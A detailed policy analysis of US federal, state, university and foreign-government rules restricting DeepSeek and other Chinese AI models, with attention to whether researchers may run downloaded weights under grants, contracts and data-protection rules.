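Several agencies restricted DeepSeek long before Congress acted. In January 2025, NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices or networks, or with agency data, according to press reports at the time. The Navy also issued a warning that month, but it only restated the Navy's limits on public AI tools. By March 2025, bureaus of the Commerce Department had told staff not to download the app or visit the website on government equipment.

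These were instructions to staff, so they mainly applied to employees. NASA's rule also covered a contractor's engineer working on a NASA laptop, and its restriction on NASA data could arguably apply to that data on the contractor's own computers. Visitors were largely unaffected, except that any website blocked on an agency's network was blocked for them too when they connected to it. The Commerce notice, as reported, covered apps and websites but left open whether employees could run downloaded weights.

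Wider rules now cover the Navy, NASA and Commerce. The Navy is part of the Defense Department, so Section 1532 applies to it. NASA and Commerce are civilian agencies and come under the Department of Homeland Security's order, so their employees can no longer argue that a local copy of R1 is allowed because it is not an app.

The Homeland Security order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the department exclude a supplier from civilian agencies after a government council on supply chain security studies the risk and makes a recommendation. According to Bot Mutiny, Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order, number 2026-01, following the council's recommendation. The ban on purchases took effect immediately and extends to DeepSeek's affiliates and to agencies' lists of approved products.

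The order does not apply to civilian agencies' national security systems or to systems that hold the most tightly controlled intelligence. Of these systems, Section 6604 covers only those that belong to an intelligence agency or are run on its behalf.

Civilian agencies can ask for exceptions to the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Chinese models for the government, including GLM-5.3. It does not need an exception to run GLM-5.3, because the order names only DeepSeek, but it would presumably need one to load DeepSeek's next model onto its own servers for the same tests.

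## Which conditions come with research money and research data?

Most university researchers never use an agency's computers. Federal rules apply to them through the contracts, grants, servers, or national laboratory supercomputer accounts that a sponsor provides. The Energy Department provides all of these, and its rule on DeepSeek may extend to machines that universities own.

### The Energy Department's DeepSeek rule

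In August 2025 the University of Idaho's heads of information technology and research told employees that the department now prohibits DeepSeek's models, including downloadable weights, on any device it owns (Ewart and Nomura, 2025, *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*). They wrote that the ban also covers equipment bought with the department's funds or connected to its networks, "either directly or indirectly".

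The part about funded equipment matters most to a laboratory. A university usually owns the server it buys with a federal grant and keeps it after the grant ends. If Idaho's account is right, nobody may load R1 on that server, even for an experiment a private donor funds.

The Department of Energy's rule on DeepSeek is a memorandum to chief information officers, dated March 28, 2025. Battelle Energy Alliance, the company that runs Idaho National Laboratory for the department, passed it on to its suppliers a month later. Wilcox (2025), in *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements*, told subcontractors that the memorandum now applied to them and to their own subcontractors. All of them had to report any DeepSeek product on a department asset or on a device that can reach a department network. Personal use on other devices was "outside of DOE's purview".

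Wilcox's letter supports Idaho's account of department devices and networks, but it doesn't mention equipment bought with the department's money. That omission is not strong evidence against Idaho's account, because Wilcox was describing a duty to report and referred readers to the memorandum for the rest. The user policy of C3+3, which gives Idaho universities access to the laboratory's supercomputers, does include funded equipment. But its wording is almost identical to Idaho's, so one may have been copied from the other, or both from the memorandum. The claim about funded equipment may therefore have only one source, and a university elsewhere should read the memorandum before relying on the claim.

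The word "indirectly" is also a problem, because almost every campus computer can reach a national laboratory's website. Wilcox's phrase, "DOE-network accessible", suggests a narrower and more workable meaning that would cover devices such as a laptop that can log in to the department's internal systems.

Researchers can't treat the Department of Energy's later policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as permission to run R1. When the policy was approved in December 2025, it exempted basic and applied research, except research to build particular AI applications for the department or the nation. The department deleted that exception in January 2026, so all basic and applied research is now exempt. The policy also doesn't apply to recipients of the department's financial assistance, unless it states otherwise. These exemptions cover only the policy's own requirements, which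 don't mention any Chinese developer. The policy leaves existing security processes in force and doesn't withdraw the DeepSeek memorandum.

### Idaho's response

Idaho's ban is wider than the federal rule it describes. The university blocked DeepSeek's website and programming interface on its networks, and DeepSeek itself on the computers it manages. Ewart and Nomura told all employees, including those with no Energy Department money, to stop using DeepSeek immediately, delete any downloaded copies, and find colleagues who were still using it.

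Previously, the university asked people to limit their use of DeepSeek outside research that its security office approved, but did not block access, according to The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus*. Under the new rule, the office still considers exceptions case by case. Ewart told the newspaper that a number of employees had been using DeepSeek's models, so the change affected existing work.

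Ewart's main explanation was that the university had to follow the department's rules to be eligible for federal funds. He also said that any university information entered into the online model "becomes part of that model". This overstates the risk, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights unless the developer later trains on it. His concern also doesn't apply to downloaded weights, which Idaho told people to delete too, so eligibility for funding better explains that instruction. The memo restricts only DeepSeek, so it doesn't stop Idaho's researchers from using Qwen.

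### Contracts, grants and laboratory accounts

A ban written for contractors doesn't automatically bind someone with a grant, because contracts and grants follow different rules. Under a contract, the government buys something from the university, such as a study or a piece of software, and the contract includes standard purchasing clauses. A grant supports work that the university proposed and is subject to the terms of the award and a separate set of regulations.

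A standard contract clause could extend the Department of Homeland Security's DeepSeek order to universities. According to the University of Minnesota's *Federal Procurement Restrictions*, the clause prohibits "providing or using as part of the performance of the contract" anything from a source that such an order excludes. A university that analyzes satellite images under a NASA contract might have to keep DeepSeek out of that analysis but could still use it in unrelated work. An order issued after the call for bids applies only if the agency adds it to the contract, though the contractor has to check for new orders and report any conflict. A contract signed in 2025 may not yet include the July 2026 order.

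Pentagon contracts come under Section 1532 instead. Some research offices may not know about it. The Association of American Universities left Section 1532 out of *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, which listed more than 20 parts of the defense act for its members.

An agency can extend a purchasing ban to grants, as the Department of Energy did with foreign drones. Its letter to the officials who manage its awards, *Prohibition on Acquiring Unmanned Aircraft Systems from Covered Foreign Entities*, applies federal limits on those drones to grants and cooperative agreements as well as contracts. The department doesn't seem to have issued a similar letter about DeepSeek. It addressed its DeepSeek memorandum to chief information officers, who manage computers rather than grants.

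A university with a grant could therefore ask which term of its award makes the DeepSeek rule binding. The timing of the award also matters. Virginia Tech tells its researchers that new awards may include another set of department orders, but that the department would have to modify an existing award to apply them to work already under way. Few universities will want to argue this with an agency that decides on their next grant, and Idaho evidently did not want to.

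Researchers who use a national laboratory's computers accept the laboratory's terms when they open an account, even if they receive no money. The C3+3 policy bars DeepSeek's weights from the Idaho supercomputers regardless of who funds the project. Idaho National Laboratory's *INL HPC Policies* also require users to get approval before they change what they use the machines for, so a physicist with time for reactor simulations can't start fine-tuning Qwen without it.

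Some laboratory terms extend to a visitor's own laptop. Argonne National Laboratory's *IT Access Agreement* (2024) applies to people who access its systems from personal devices, and bars them from using "prohibited products" in any Argonne-related work. The agreement predates DeepSeek's R1, but it refers to a separate list of products, so the laboratory can add to that list without asking everyone to sign again.

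A laboratory can also stop offering a model without banning it. Argonne runs open-weight models on its own hardware, and researchers send them prompts over the internet. An early version of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF Inference Endpoints* listed six Qwen models, with up to 235 billion weights, and no DeepSeek model. By June 2026 the facility listed no model from a Chinese developer and had replaced Qwen with Llama in its sample code for analyzing images.

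The facility gives no reason for the change. It also dropped some older Llama and Mistral models, so part of the change may be routine turnover. But age alone can't explain it, because Argonne kept Llama 3.1, which is older than Qwen3. Researchers can ask the facility to add a model, and the page doesn't rule out a Chinese one.

### The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health

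The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund much of US academic research, but neither appears to have a public rule against using Chinese models in work it funds. A university group with an NSF grant can apparently fine-tune Qwen or DeepSeek on its own server, unless its university or award forbids it. Individual programs could add such a condition, so it is worth checking the award terms.

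Both agencies do forbid peer reviewers to put confidential grant applications into outside generative AI tools, whether DeepSeek or an American chatbot. Other conditions concern people and institutions. COGR, an association of research universities, has tabulated research security requirements that include disclosure forms, training, and certifications about foreign talent programs.

The rules are stricter inside the agencies because the Homeland Security order covers their own systems. A scientist at NIH's campus in Maryland would need an exception to run R1 on an NIH server, while a university scientist with an NIH grant might not need any federal permission.

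General federal grant regulations already forbid universities from spending grant money on certain telecom equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies. The government could add a similar rule for Chinese AI models, though a ban on spending would hardly affect models whose weights are free to download.

### Bulk personal data

A researcher may be allowed to use a model but not to give it certain data. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025. It restricts deals that give China, five other countries, or companies and people tied to them access to large amounts of Americans' data. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in China, so the rule covers them.

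The amount that counts as "bulk" depends on the kind of data, added up over 12 months:

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Listed identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers | 100,000 people |

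The rule also counts anonymized and encrypted records, so removing names doesn't exempt them. The forty interview transcripts in the earlier example fall far below the limits for health records and identifiers, so pasting them into DeepSeek's app would probably not break this rule, though it might still be unwise.

Suppose instead that a hospital paid DeepSeek to summarize 20,000 patient records through its API. Under the rule, this would be a vendor agreement. The hospital could go ahead only if it met federal security requirements that keep the Chinese company from reading the data in usable form, but DeepSeek's hosted model would need to read the records to summarize them. For bulk genomic data, the rule forbids such an agreement outright. It is less clear how the rule applies to DeepSeek's free app, because a vendor agreement has to involve payment or "other consideration".

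The rule has no general exemption for research, but it exempts transactions carried out under a federal grant or contract, and some clinical trials that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. This makes it stricter for privately funded research. A hospital may share bulk genomic data with a Chinese laboratory under a federal grant, but the same arrangement would be illegal if a foundation funded the study. The exemption applies only to this rule, so the terms of the federal grant may still forbid the transfer.

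Running a model locally usually avoids the rule, because no patient data goes to China. A hospital could still have a problem if it later trains a downloaded model on its records and sells access to the result. The Justice Department warns, for example, that licensing a chatbot to a Chinese company may break the rule if the chatbot can reproduce the health data it was trained on.

### Controlled unclassified information

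Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect even though it is not secret. It includes some technical data about weapons and some information about vulnerable infrastructure. A university may receive it from a sponsor or produce it under a contract.

The rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) apply as soon as the university stores or processes it, even if the university never sends it abroad. A Pentagon contractor's computers must meet a federal standard with 110 security requirements, and any outside cloud service that handles CUI needs comparable protection. Pasting CUI into DeepSeek's app or an ordinary ChatGPT account would break these rules.

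Running Qwen locally on an ordinary laboratory server keeps the information on campus, but the server may lack the required controls. The standard also requires the university to control which software people install, so its security staff could refuse to allow the model's weights even on an approved machine. The same requirements would apply to Llama, an American model.

National laboratories apply these limits to their own tools. Berkeley Lab's *Generative AI Tools and Data Protection* lets approved staff use Google's Gemini for controlled unclassified information (CUI) within a special program. It limits CBorg, the laboratory's own AI service, to non-sensitive work. The C3+3 policy for the Idaho supercomputers does not currently allow CUI.

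The CUI rules have no general exemption for research, but many projects never involve CUI. A group that studies emergent misalignment with public data and plans to publish everything will usually have none. A project that tests how well a model finds flaws in a military system is much more likely to involve it. In either case, the sponsor should specify in the contract what needs protection.

### Controlled-access health data

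NIH keeps many genetic and health datasets in repositories that researchers must apply to use. A scientist describes the project, an NIH committee approves it, and the university signs an agreement that limits who may see the data and for what purpose. Since April 2025, NIH has refused access to institutions in China and other countries of concern.

NIH's data access terms apply as soon as a researcher has access, even to one person's record. Sending any of this data to DeepSeek would give it to an unapproved outsider. There is no research exemption, because NIH grants access only for research.

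Running a model locally keeps the data with approved users, but terms that NIH introduced in January 2025 also require those users to keep the data on systems that meet the federal standard for CUI. Individual computing centers may be stricter. NERSC, a national supercomputing center at Berkeley Lab, doesn't allow protected health information or personally identifiable information on its machines, so a researcher can't process patient records there with any model.

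Data conditions can also restrict what researchers do with a trained model. In a 2025 notice on generative AI, NIH warned that models can leak the genomic data they were trained on, and told researchers not to share such models outside the approved project or keep them after it ends. Safety researchers often publish their fine-tuned weights so that others can check the results. A group that fine-tuned any model on controlled genomic data, whether Qwen or an American one, couldn't publish the weights, even if it had done all the work on an isolated server.

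### One laboratory with three sources of money

Suppose a university group wants to fine-tune a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on examples of bad security advice, and then compare how misaligned they become. It has a grant from a private foundation, a contract with the Pentagon, and a server that it bought with an Energy Department grant. The training examples are public and contain no personal data or CUI. Leaving aside the university's own policies, the federal position is roughly this:

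| Situation | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation pays, and the group uses a privately bought server | Allowed | Allowed |
| Work is part of the Pentagon contract, on any machine | Barred without a waiver | Allowed, unless the Pentagon has issued guidance against it |
| Foundation pays, but the group uses the Energy Department server | Barred, if Idaho's account of the rule is right | Allowed |

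The group has the most freedom with the foundation's money, because federal contract rules don't apply to it and only the foundation's terms do. The group could use this money to buy a server, or rent one from an American cloud company and load both sets of weights there.

Section 1532 applies to the work, not the machine, so using a server that the foundation paid for doesn't exempt work on the Pentagon contract. It would be risky to run the DeepSeek half of the experiment with foundation money and then deliver the full comparison to the Pentagon, which could reasonably say that the group had used DeepSeek to perform the contract. The same problem could arise if the group charged a student's hours on the DeepSeek runs to the contract.

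Federal grant rules generally let a university use a server bought with a grant for other projects if this doesn't interfere with the original one, so the foundation's experiment may run there. But if Idaho describes the rule correctly, the DeepSeek weights can't be used on it, whoever pays for the experiment. A group that trained on its private server but saved its DeepSeek files on a disk array bought with the Energy Department grant would have the same problem. It is less clear whether the rule covers a rented cloud server, since renting computer time is not obviously a purchase of equipment.

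If the group had bought the server under a subcontract from Idaho National Laboratory, Wilcox's letter would apply directly. The group would then need to know whether the department or the university owns the server. It is plainly a department asset if the department owns it. If the university does, whether it counts as one again depends on the memorandum's terms for funded equipment.

The group's safest plan is to fine-tune the DeepSeek model on a privately bought machine, charge all that work to the foundation, and keep the results out of anything it delivers to the Pentagon. The group can fine-tune Qwen on the Energy Department server, and can use Qwen in the contract work once the Pentagon's contracting office confirms that no guidance forbids it.

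The university could still say no. Idaho's memo would require the group to delete the DeepSeek weights even from a server the foundation had paid for, unless the security office granted an exception. Universities sometimes prefer one rule for everyone so that they don't have to track which grant paid for which machine. The University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus does this for telecom and surveillance equipment. According to its *Federal Procurement and Use Restrictions for Software, Equipment, and Other Items*, it doesn't support the banned products on any university system, "regardless of funding".

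## What have states and universities banned, and what do they leave to researchers?

A public university in the United States is usually part of its state's government, so a governor can restrict which models its researchers run even if they receive no federal funding. Most state orders on Chinese AI deal with phones, office computers and campus networks. Universities have had to decide for themselves how the orders apply to research, and they have reached different conclusions.

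### How Virginia's order became a campus rule

Glenn Youngkin, then Governor of Virginia, signed Executive Order 46 on February 11, 2025, citing as precedent his 2022 order against apps from the makers of TikTok and WeChat. Most of his evidence concerned DeepSeek's app and servers. For example, researchers had found that the app contained code that could send login details to state-owned China Mobile, and that a DeepSeek database exposed users' chat histories. Only one item concerned the model itself, which failed to block any harmful prompt in tests by Cisco.

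State employees had one day to delete DeepSeek's applications, and executive agencies had a week to confirm in writing that they had complied. The order's only exception is for public safety, not research, and a state secretary has to certify it.

Ten days later, George Mason University's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025) applied the order to the campus and made it somewhat wider. Youngkin's order covered the state's wireless networks, but George Mason's ban covers university networks in general. This includes the network in its residence halls, so a student can't use DeepSeek over that network, even on a personal laptop. The university doesn't restrict the use of DeepSeek on personal devices, over outside networks and "for personal business". A professor who uses DeepSeek at home for a university project isn't doing personal business, but the order doesn't seem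 to forbid it.

William & Mary's *DeepSeek AI is no longer permitted on W&M's network and devices* (2025) likewise covers the whole university network, including the marine science institute. Neither university offers a research exception, presumably because the order gave them no power to create one. Neither university says whether the order covers downloaded weights. The order stays in force until a governor amends or rescinds it.

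### New York and North Dakota

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, banned DeepSeek from state-managed devices and networks on February 10, 2025, according to NY1's *Hochul issues ban on DeepSeek AI on government devices, networks* (2025). The State University of New York (SUNY) told its campuses in a memo that the ban "does not formally extend" to its own devices and networks, but that it would follow the ban for its "non-research uses."

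The memo directs state-operated campuses to prohibit DeepSeek on the systems they manage, and strongly recommends that community colleges do the same. It also tells campuses to create an exception for research. The vice president for research, or equivalent, must confirm that a project needs DeepSeek, and the chief information security officer must confirm that access won't endanger the campus network.

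Not all campuses set up that procedure. Alfred State College's *Restricted App* sends requests to the provost, the director of technology services and the information security officer. SUNY Geneseo's *DeepSeek AI Banned on Campus Devices* (2025) requires written approval from the chief information officer. The University at Buffalo is one of the system's main research universities, but its notice, Zamer's *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* (2026), mentions no exception, though it gives an email address for researchers with questions. A researcher at Buffalo could easily conclude that DeepSeek is off limits, even though SUNY had told the campus to provide a way to use it.

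North Dakota's universities also acted without a state order requiring them to. North Dakota Information Technology's *Prohibited Technologies Policy* (2025) covers the university system's central office but not its campuses. The system still banned the DeepSeek app from its network and devices, and its chancellor announced the ban in March 2025. North Dakota University System's *DeepSeek AI app blocked from NDUS network* (2025) cites advice from the National Security Agency and the example of other governments, and includes no exception for research.

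The University of North Dakota had already cut off access in February. Its *Advisory on Use of DeepSeek for Institutional Purposes* (2025) gives three reasons: the service sent data to servers owned by ByteDance, used an outdated encryption method, and built the same encryption keys into every copy of the app. None of these applies to running DeepSeek's weights on a laboratory server. But the university also told people not to use DeepSeek with its "data, systems, or resources", which, taken literally, would include that server.

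### States that name other developers

Virginia and New York named only DeepSeek, so their orders don't cover Qwen. The Texas ban is broader. The state has kept a list of prohibited technologies since December 2022, and Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* added DeepSeek to it in January 2025. A year later, Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) added 26 more names, including Alibaba (which develops Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax, StepFun, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, along with makers of batteries, televisions and cheap clothes.

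The governor's office wrote that the additions followed a threat assessment by Texas Cyber Command, a new state agency, but its announcement included none of the findings. In a letter that month, Abbott (2026) put the agency in charge of adding technologies to the list, so it can grow without a new law. The list also covers "any subsidiary or affiliate" of a listed company. Texas A&M University (2024) noted in slides from before DeepSeek's listing that the state had not defined those words. Staff did not have to investigate who owned a supplier, but had to act once someone told them of a link to a listed company.

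Some other states have gone beyond DeepSeek, though none of them names Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu:

- Tennessee banned Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks online, in March 2025. Office of the Tennessee Governor's *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025) describes Manus as owned by Alibaba, which appears to be a mistake, since a startup called Butterfly Effect made it.
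- Alabama banned Manus and DeepSeek later that month and set up a way to block other software from "countries of concern", according to National Law Review's *More States Ban Foreign AI Tools on Government Devices* (2025).
- Nebraska's governor banned software created or owned by "affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party" from state networks and devices, as StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) reported. Whether that includes Qwen depends on whether Alibaba counts as an affiliate.
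- Kansas legislators passed a bill that covers DeepSeek's models and any other AI model that a "country of concern" controls, directly or indirectly. Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* applies to every state "institution", a word that probably includes public universities, and has exceptions only for law enforcement and cybersecurity investigations.

Louisiana's order is unusual because it directly targets education. In September 2025, the Office of the Louisiana Governor announced a ban on free AI tools "created and operated by hostile foreign governments" in schools, colleges and state agencies. The governor's order adds that programs like DeepSeek "have no place in our universities". The Vermilion's *AI Red Scare* (2025) points out that DeepSeek is the only program the order names.

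The announcement's wording is a poor fit for open-weight models, because no foreign government operates R1 when a Louisiana university runs it on its own server. A cautious university lawyer may still decide that the governor meant to keep DeepSeek off campus in any form.

### One Texas list, several campus rules

Texas universities have to follow the state's list, but they have interpreted it differently. Five days after the state listed DeepSeek, McLarty (2025), the Texas A&M University System's deputy security chief, told the system's universities in *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance* that the state had not clarified whether it meant to ban the open-weight model. He presumed that "DeepSeek" meant the company and everything it makes, because the list covers developers as well as applications. Universities in the system therefore had to keep the model off their machines and off personal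 devices used for state business.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* instead lists "DeepSeek (app)", which suggests a narrower reading, but it also refers staff to the state's full list, where the entry is just "DeepSeek". The university has blocked the listed technologies since February 2025. It forbids staff to use them on any personal device they also use for university work, including research. It later confirmed that the expanded list applies to its campus Wi-Fi, according to Fox Business' *Major Texas university adds Shein to list of banned Chinese companies*.

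The Texas A&M University System's *Covered Applications and Prohibited Technologies* (2026), revised in June, has the most detailed research exception of any US university policy considered here. It allows a researcher to use a prohibited technology if the technology is "critical to the project" and the university has approved a plan to protect its data and networks. The head of the university must personally approve each exception and report it to Texas Cyber Command. A university may also set up a separate network for prohibited technologies with its head's approval.

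Before January 2026, the state's list would not have stopped a group at Texas A&M from fine-tuning Qwen on a university server. Now Alibaba is on the list, and by McLarty's reasoning the listing covers its model weights. The group would have to convince the university's president that Qwen is critical. That should be easy for a group studying Chinese censorship, as Casademunt and colleagues did, but harder for one that chose Qwen because it comes in many sizes.

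The group can't avoid the problem by moving the work to a personal laptop. A&M bars employees from keeping prohibited technologies on any personal device they use for state business, which includes reading university email. It also bars devices with those technologies from its internal networks.

Texas A&M restricts DeepSeek and Qwen less than TikTok, which falls under a separate state law on social media. Its rules allow no research exception for TikTok.

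Elsewhere in Texas, the University of Houston System's *Prohibited Technology Exception Request* has boxes for research and teaching, a question about what would happen if the university refused, and an option to request a permanent exception. Texas Southmost College (2026) told staff using a listed technology on state systems for research to stop and ask the IT department for an approved alternative. It did not mention exceptions, but the rule applied only to state-owned devices, computers and networks.

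Texas also restricts what universities buy. The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers* bars them from signing or renewing contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software from the listed companies.

### Universities that set their own terms

Two universities in British Columbia give the clearest permission to use downloaded weights. Each reviewed the evidence itself and based its restrictions on its own information security policies. UBC blocks DeepSeek's applications on its network but lists the downloaded model among the alternatives for people who need AI tools for research, learning or professional work. Six weeks later, the University of Victoria published a similar notice, UVic (2025), which allows people who need the model for research to download it and run it locally but does not extend this permission to teaching or office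 work. Neither university calls the model safe.

In April 2025, UNSW, a university in Sydney, announced that DeepSeek "technologies and services" would no longer be accessible on its networks or from its devices, building on advice from the Australian government (UNSW, 2025). The notice doesn't distinguish between the application and the model, and "technologies" could well include the weights. Researchers may ask the office of the deputy vice-chancellor for research and enterprise for an exemption, which it considers case by case. The notice gives no criteria or deadline for a decision. It also forbids staff to put UNSW data into DeepSeek "under any circumstances", so even an exempt project might be unable to use the university's data.

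Washington University in St. Louis did not announce a ban, but Minton, in *Specific guidance on the use of generative AI*, told the university that DeepSeek was not safe for non-public information. She distinguished the public version from copies that researchers run locally, and wrote that the university "cannot speak to the safety of the local versions" but would keep evaluating them. The university has neither prohibited nor approved local use, so the safest reading is that researchers can run R1 locally on public data but should ask before giving it anything confidential.

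Fred Hutch, a cancer research center in Seattle, has one of the strictest rules, though it applies only to the center's research computing cluster. The rule prohibits any use of DeepSeek there, including "models, APIs, websites, or wrapped tools", because of surveillance and security concerns. A separate rule bars every AI tool that sends prompts or other data to outside servers. That rule already addresses surveillance through the app, so the DeepSeek rule mainly adds a ban on running the weights locally. The cluster guidelines do not name Qwen.

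### The policies compared

The table compares the main policies based on their wording. "Not addressed" means the university doesn't mention downloaded weights, so a researcher would have to ask.

| Institution | Date | What it names | Devices and networks | Downloaded weights | Exception | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason University | Feb. 2025 | DeepSeek and its other applications | University devices and networks | Not addressed | Law enforcement only | State public safety secretary |
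| William & Mary | Feb. 2025 | DeepSeek and its other applications | University devices and network | Not addressed | Public safety only | State public safety secretary |
| SUNY | Around July 2025 | DeepSeek | Campus-managed systems | Not addressed | Research | Research vice president and security chief |
| North Dakota University System | Mar. 2025 | DeepSeek app | System devices and network | Not addressed | None mentioned | Not stated |
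| Texas A&M University System | Revised June 2026 | Everything on the state list, including Alibaba | University devices and networks; personal devices used for work | DeepSeek's presumed banned since 2025 | Research, if the technology is critical | Head of each university |
| University of Texas at Austin | Blocked since Feb. 2025 | State list, with "DeepSeek (app)" | University equipment and Wi-Fi; personal devices used for work | Not addressed | None mentioned | Not stated |
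| UBC | Mar. 2025 | DeepSeek applications | University devices and network; personal devices used for work | Allowed | Not needed for weights | Not applicable |
| UVic | May 2025 | DeepSeek web and mobile apps | University devices and network; personal devices used for work | Allowed for research | Not needed for weights | Not applicable |
| UNSW | Apr. 2025 | DeepSeek "technologies and services" | University devices and networks | Not addressed | Research, case by case | Deputy vice-chancellor's office |
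| Washington University in St. Louis | Undated | DeepSeek | No device ban; unsafe for non-public data | Still evaluating | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Fred Hutch | Undated | DeepSeek | Research computing cluster | Banned | None mentioned | Not stated |

Only the Virginia and Texas universities in the table acted under a state order that bound them, and even they chose some of the restrictions themselves. George Mason extended Virginia's rule beyond wireless networks, and A&M treated DeepSeek's weights as banned although Texas had not said they were. SUNY's campuses have to follow the system's directions, but no state order required the system to issue them. The universities in North Dakota, Canada, Australia and St. Louis, and Fred Hutch, used their own judgment, though several pointed to government advice or bans. The University of Idaho instead banned even the downloadable weights to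 comply with the Energy Department's rule, as Ewart and Nomura explained.

Institutions that are legally required to restrict Chinese AI aren't always stricter with researchers than those that choose to. A&M must follow the state's list but has a detailed research exception, while Fred Hutch set its own rule and has no such exception in its cluster guidelines. Who drafted the policy, and whether they considered local use, may matter as much as the law.

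### How universities grant exceptions and enforce the bans

No university or state appears to have published how many research exceptions it has granted or refused, or how long applicants wait. Texas Cyber Command should have some of these figures, because A&M's universities have to report every exception to it. The only sign of delay is an undated notice in which the University of Texas at Arlington told staff that its requests for teaching and research exceptions were "still pending" with the University of Texas System. The notice may predate DeepSeek's listing, so it is weak evidence of how requests for Chinese models fare now.

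There is more evidence about enforcement, nearly all of it about blocking websites and apps. McLarty wrote that A&M would use a filter that stops computers on its networks from looking up the banned companies' web addresses, and encouraged universities to add firewall rules and block the apps on machines they manage. These measures work well against DeepSeek's website, but they don't affect weights already saved to a server, and they wouldn't stop a download from Hugging Face unless the university blocked that site too.

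A&M's rules also require its universities to be able to remotely uninstall prohibited software from devices they own. This is practical for an office laptop but harder on a research server that a laboratory administers itself, where a model is a large file that researchers can give any name.

Texas State University's *Standards for Technologies Prohibited by Regulation* lists reviews of research activity and grants among the measures that the university has taken or will take. Such a review could catch something a network filter misses, such as a proposal that names Qwen before anyone has downloaded it.

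Universities have published little about people who break the rules. North Dakota's chancellor said that several campuses had noticed students downloading DeepSeek before the university system blocked it, but he mentioned no penalties. UBC warns that anyone who breaches its security standards may face the full range of disciplinary action. No university seems to have reported disciplining a researcher for running a Chinese model.

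## What do governments outside the United States restrict?

The Czech government and two Australian states have rules for public bodies that block DeepSeek's app but allow the downloaded model. UBC and the University of Victoria also block the app but let researchers run the downloaded model. Most other governments that have acted restrict DeepSeek on official devices, while privacy regulators in Italy, Germany and South Korea have taken action against the app itself. In nearly every case, DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer they name.

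### Australia

Stephanie Foster, who heads Australia's Department of Home Affairs, issued Direction 001-2025 on national security grounds on February 4, 2025. It requires federal bodies to block "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" and remove any they already have. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes her concerns about DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government".

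The direction binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*, means federal departments and agencies but not bodies such as the broadcaster ABC or Australia Post. It doesn't bind public universities either. Most were created under state law, and the Australian National University, created under federal law, is a separate corporate body, as is the national science agency, CSIRO. Scientists who work inside a department, such as those in the Defence Department's laboratories, must comply. Agencies can seek an exemption only for national security or regulatory work, so a research purpose alone isn't enough.

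The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, a public list of these orders, doesn't explain whether "products" include downloaded weights. The South Australian Government (2025) and the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* use the same definition, which covers everything DeepSeek or its affiliates supply "directly or indirectly". It excludes open-source language models if the "entire codebase" is available for inspection, the model is "deployed locally on a government ...", and the agency has taken appropriate precautions. Both states were following the federal direction and may well have copied the definition from it, but a federal agency should check the direction before relying on this definition.

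On a strict reading, R1 might not meet the condition about the codebase, because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights and the code needed to run them, but not its training data or all of its training code. The exemption would then cover hardly any DeepSeek model, so the states presumably meant the files that DeepSeek does publish.

A copy of R1 hosted by an American cloud company is harder to classify. It doesn't run on a government system, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover it, and a cautious official could decide that DeepSeek supplies it "indirectly".

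Neither South Australia's ruling nor Victoria's guideline mentions universities. The South Australian ruling binds the state's public sector agencies and anyone else generally subject to a minister's direction, which probably excludes self-governing universities. Victoria's guideline binds "public service bodies and public entities", which are expected to apply it to contractors and consultants with access to government networks, data or devices. A university team that analyzes Victorian hospital records on a government laptop could therefore have to follow the guideline for that work.

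In its own direction on DeepSeek, the WA Government (2025) told Western Australian agencies that its position "does not extend to the use of other AI products", so the direction doesn't stop them from using Qwen. They still have to follow the state's general AI policy.

The federal rules became easier to extend in October 2025, when Foster issued Direction 004-2025. Cyber Daily reported that agencies must now remove any product on a central deny list, including products that Home Affairs adds later. The department could therefore add Qwen without a new direction. From February 2, 2026, agencies also needed a process for authorizing certain applications and web services, and a policy of considering whether to share their risk assessments.

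When the direction came out, the public part of the list had only three entries. iTnews described them as TikTok, the Russian company Kaspersky's security software, and an AI product built on DeepSeek's open-source model. The reporter was probably describing DeepSeek's own chatbot, but if the list itself used that wording, it might cover other companies' products based on R1.

### The Czech Republic

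The Czech rules are the clearest on model weights. On July 9, 2025, the national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, signed its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek*, which covers products including DeepSeek's website and programming interface. The warning "does not apply to security testing, research and analysis" of those products. It also exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if their entire source code is public and they run locally "without the ability to communicate with servers" that DeepSeek or its affiliates use.

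The two exemptions help different researchers. The research exemption covers the study of DeepSeek's products, such as testing its app for security flaws, but not every project that uses one. Someone who fine-tunes R1 to study emergent misalignment can instead rely on the exemption for local models, which applies whatever the purpose of the work but has the same awkward condition about source code as the Australian definition.

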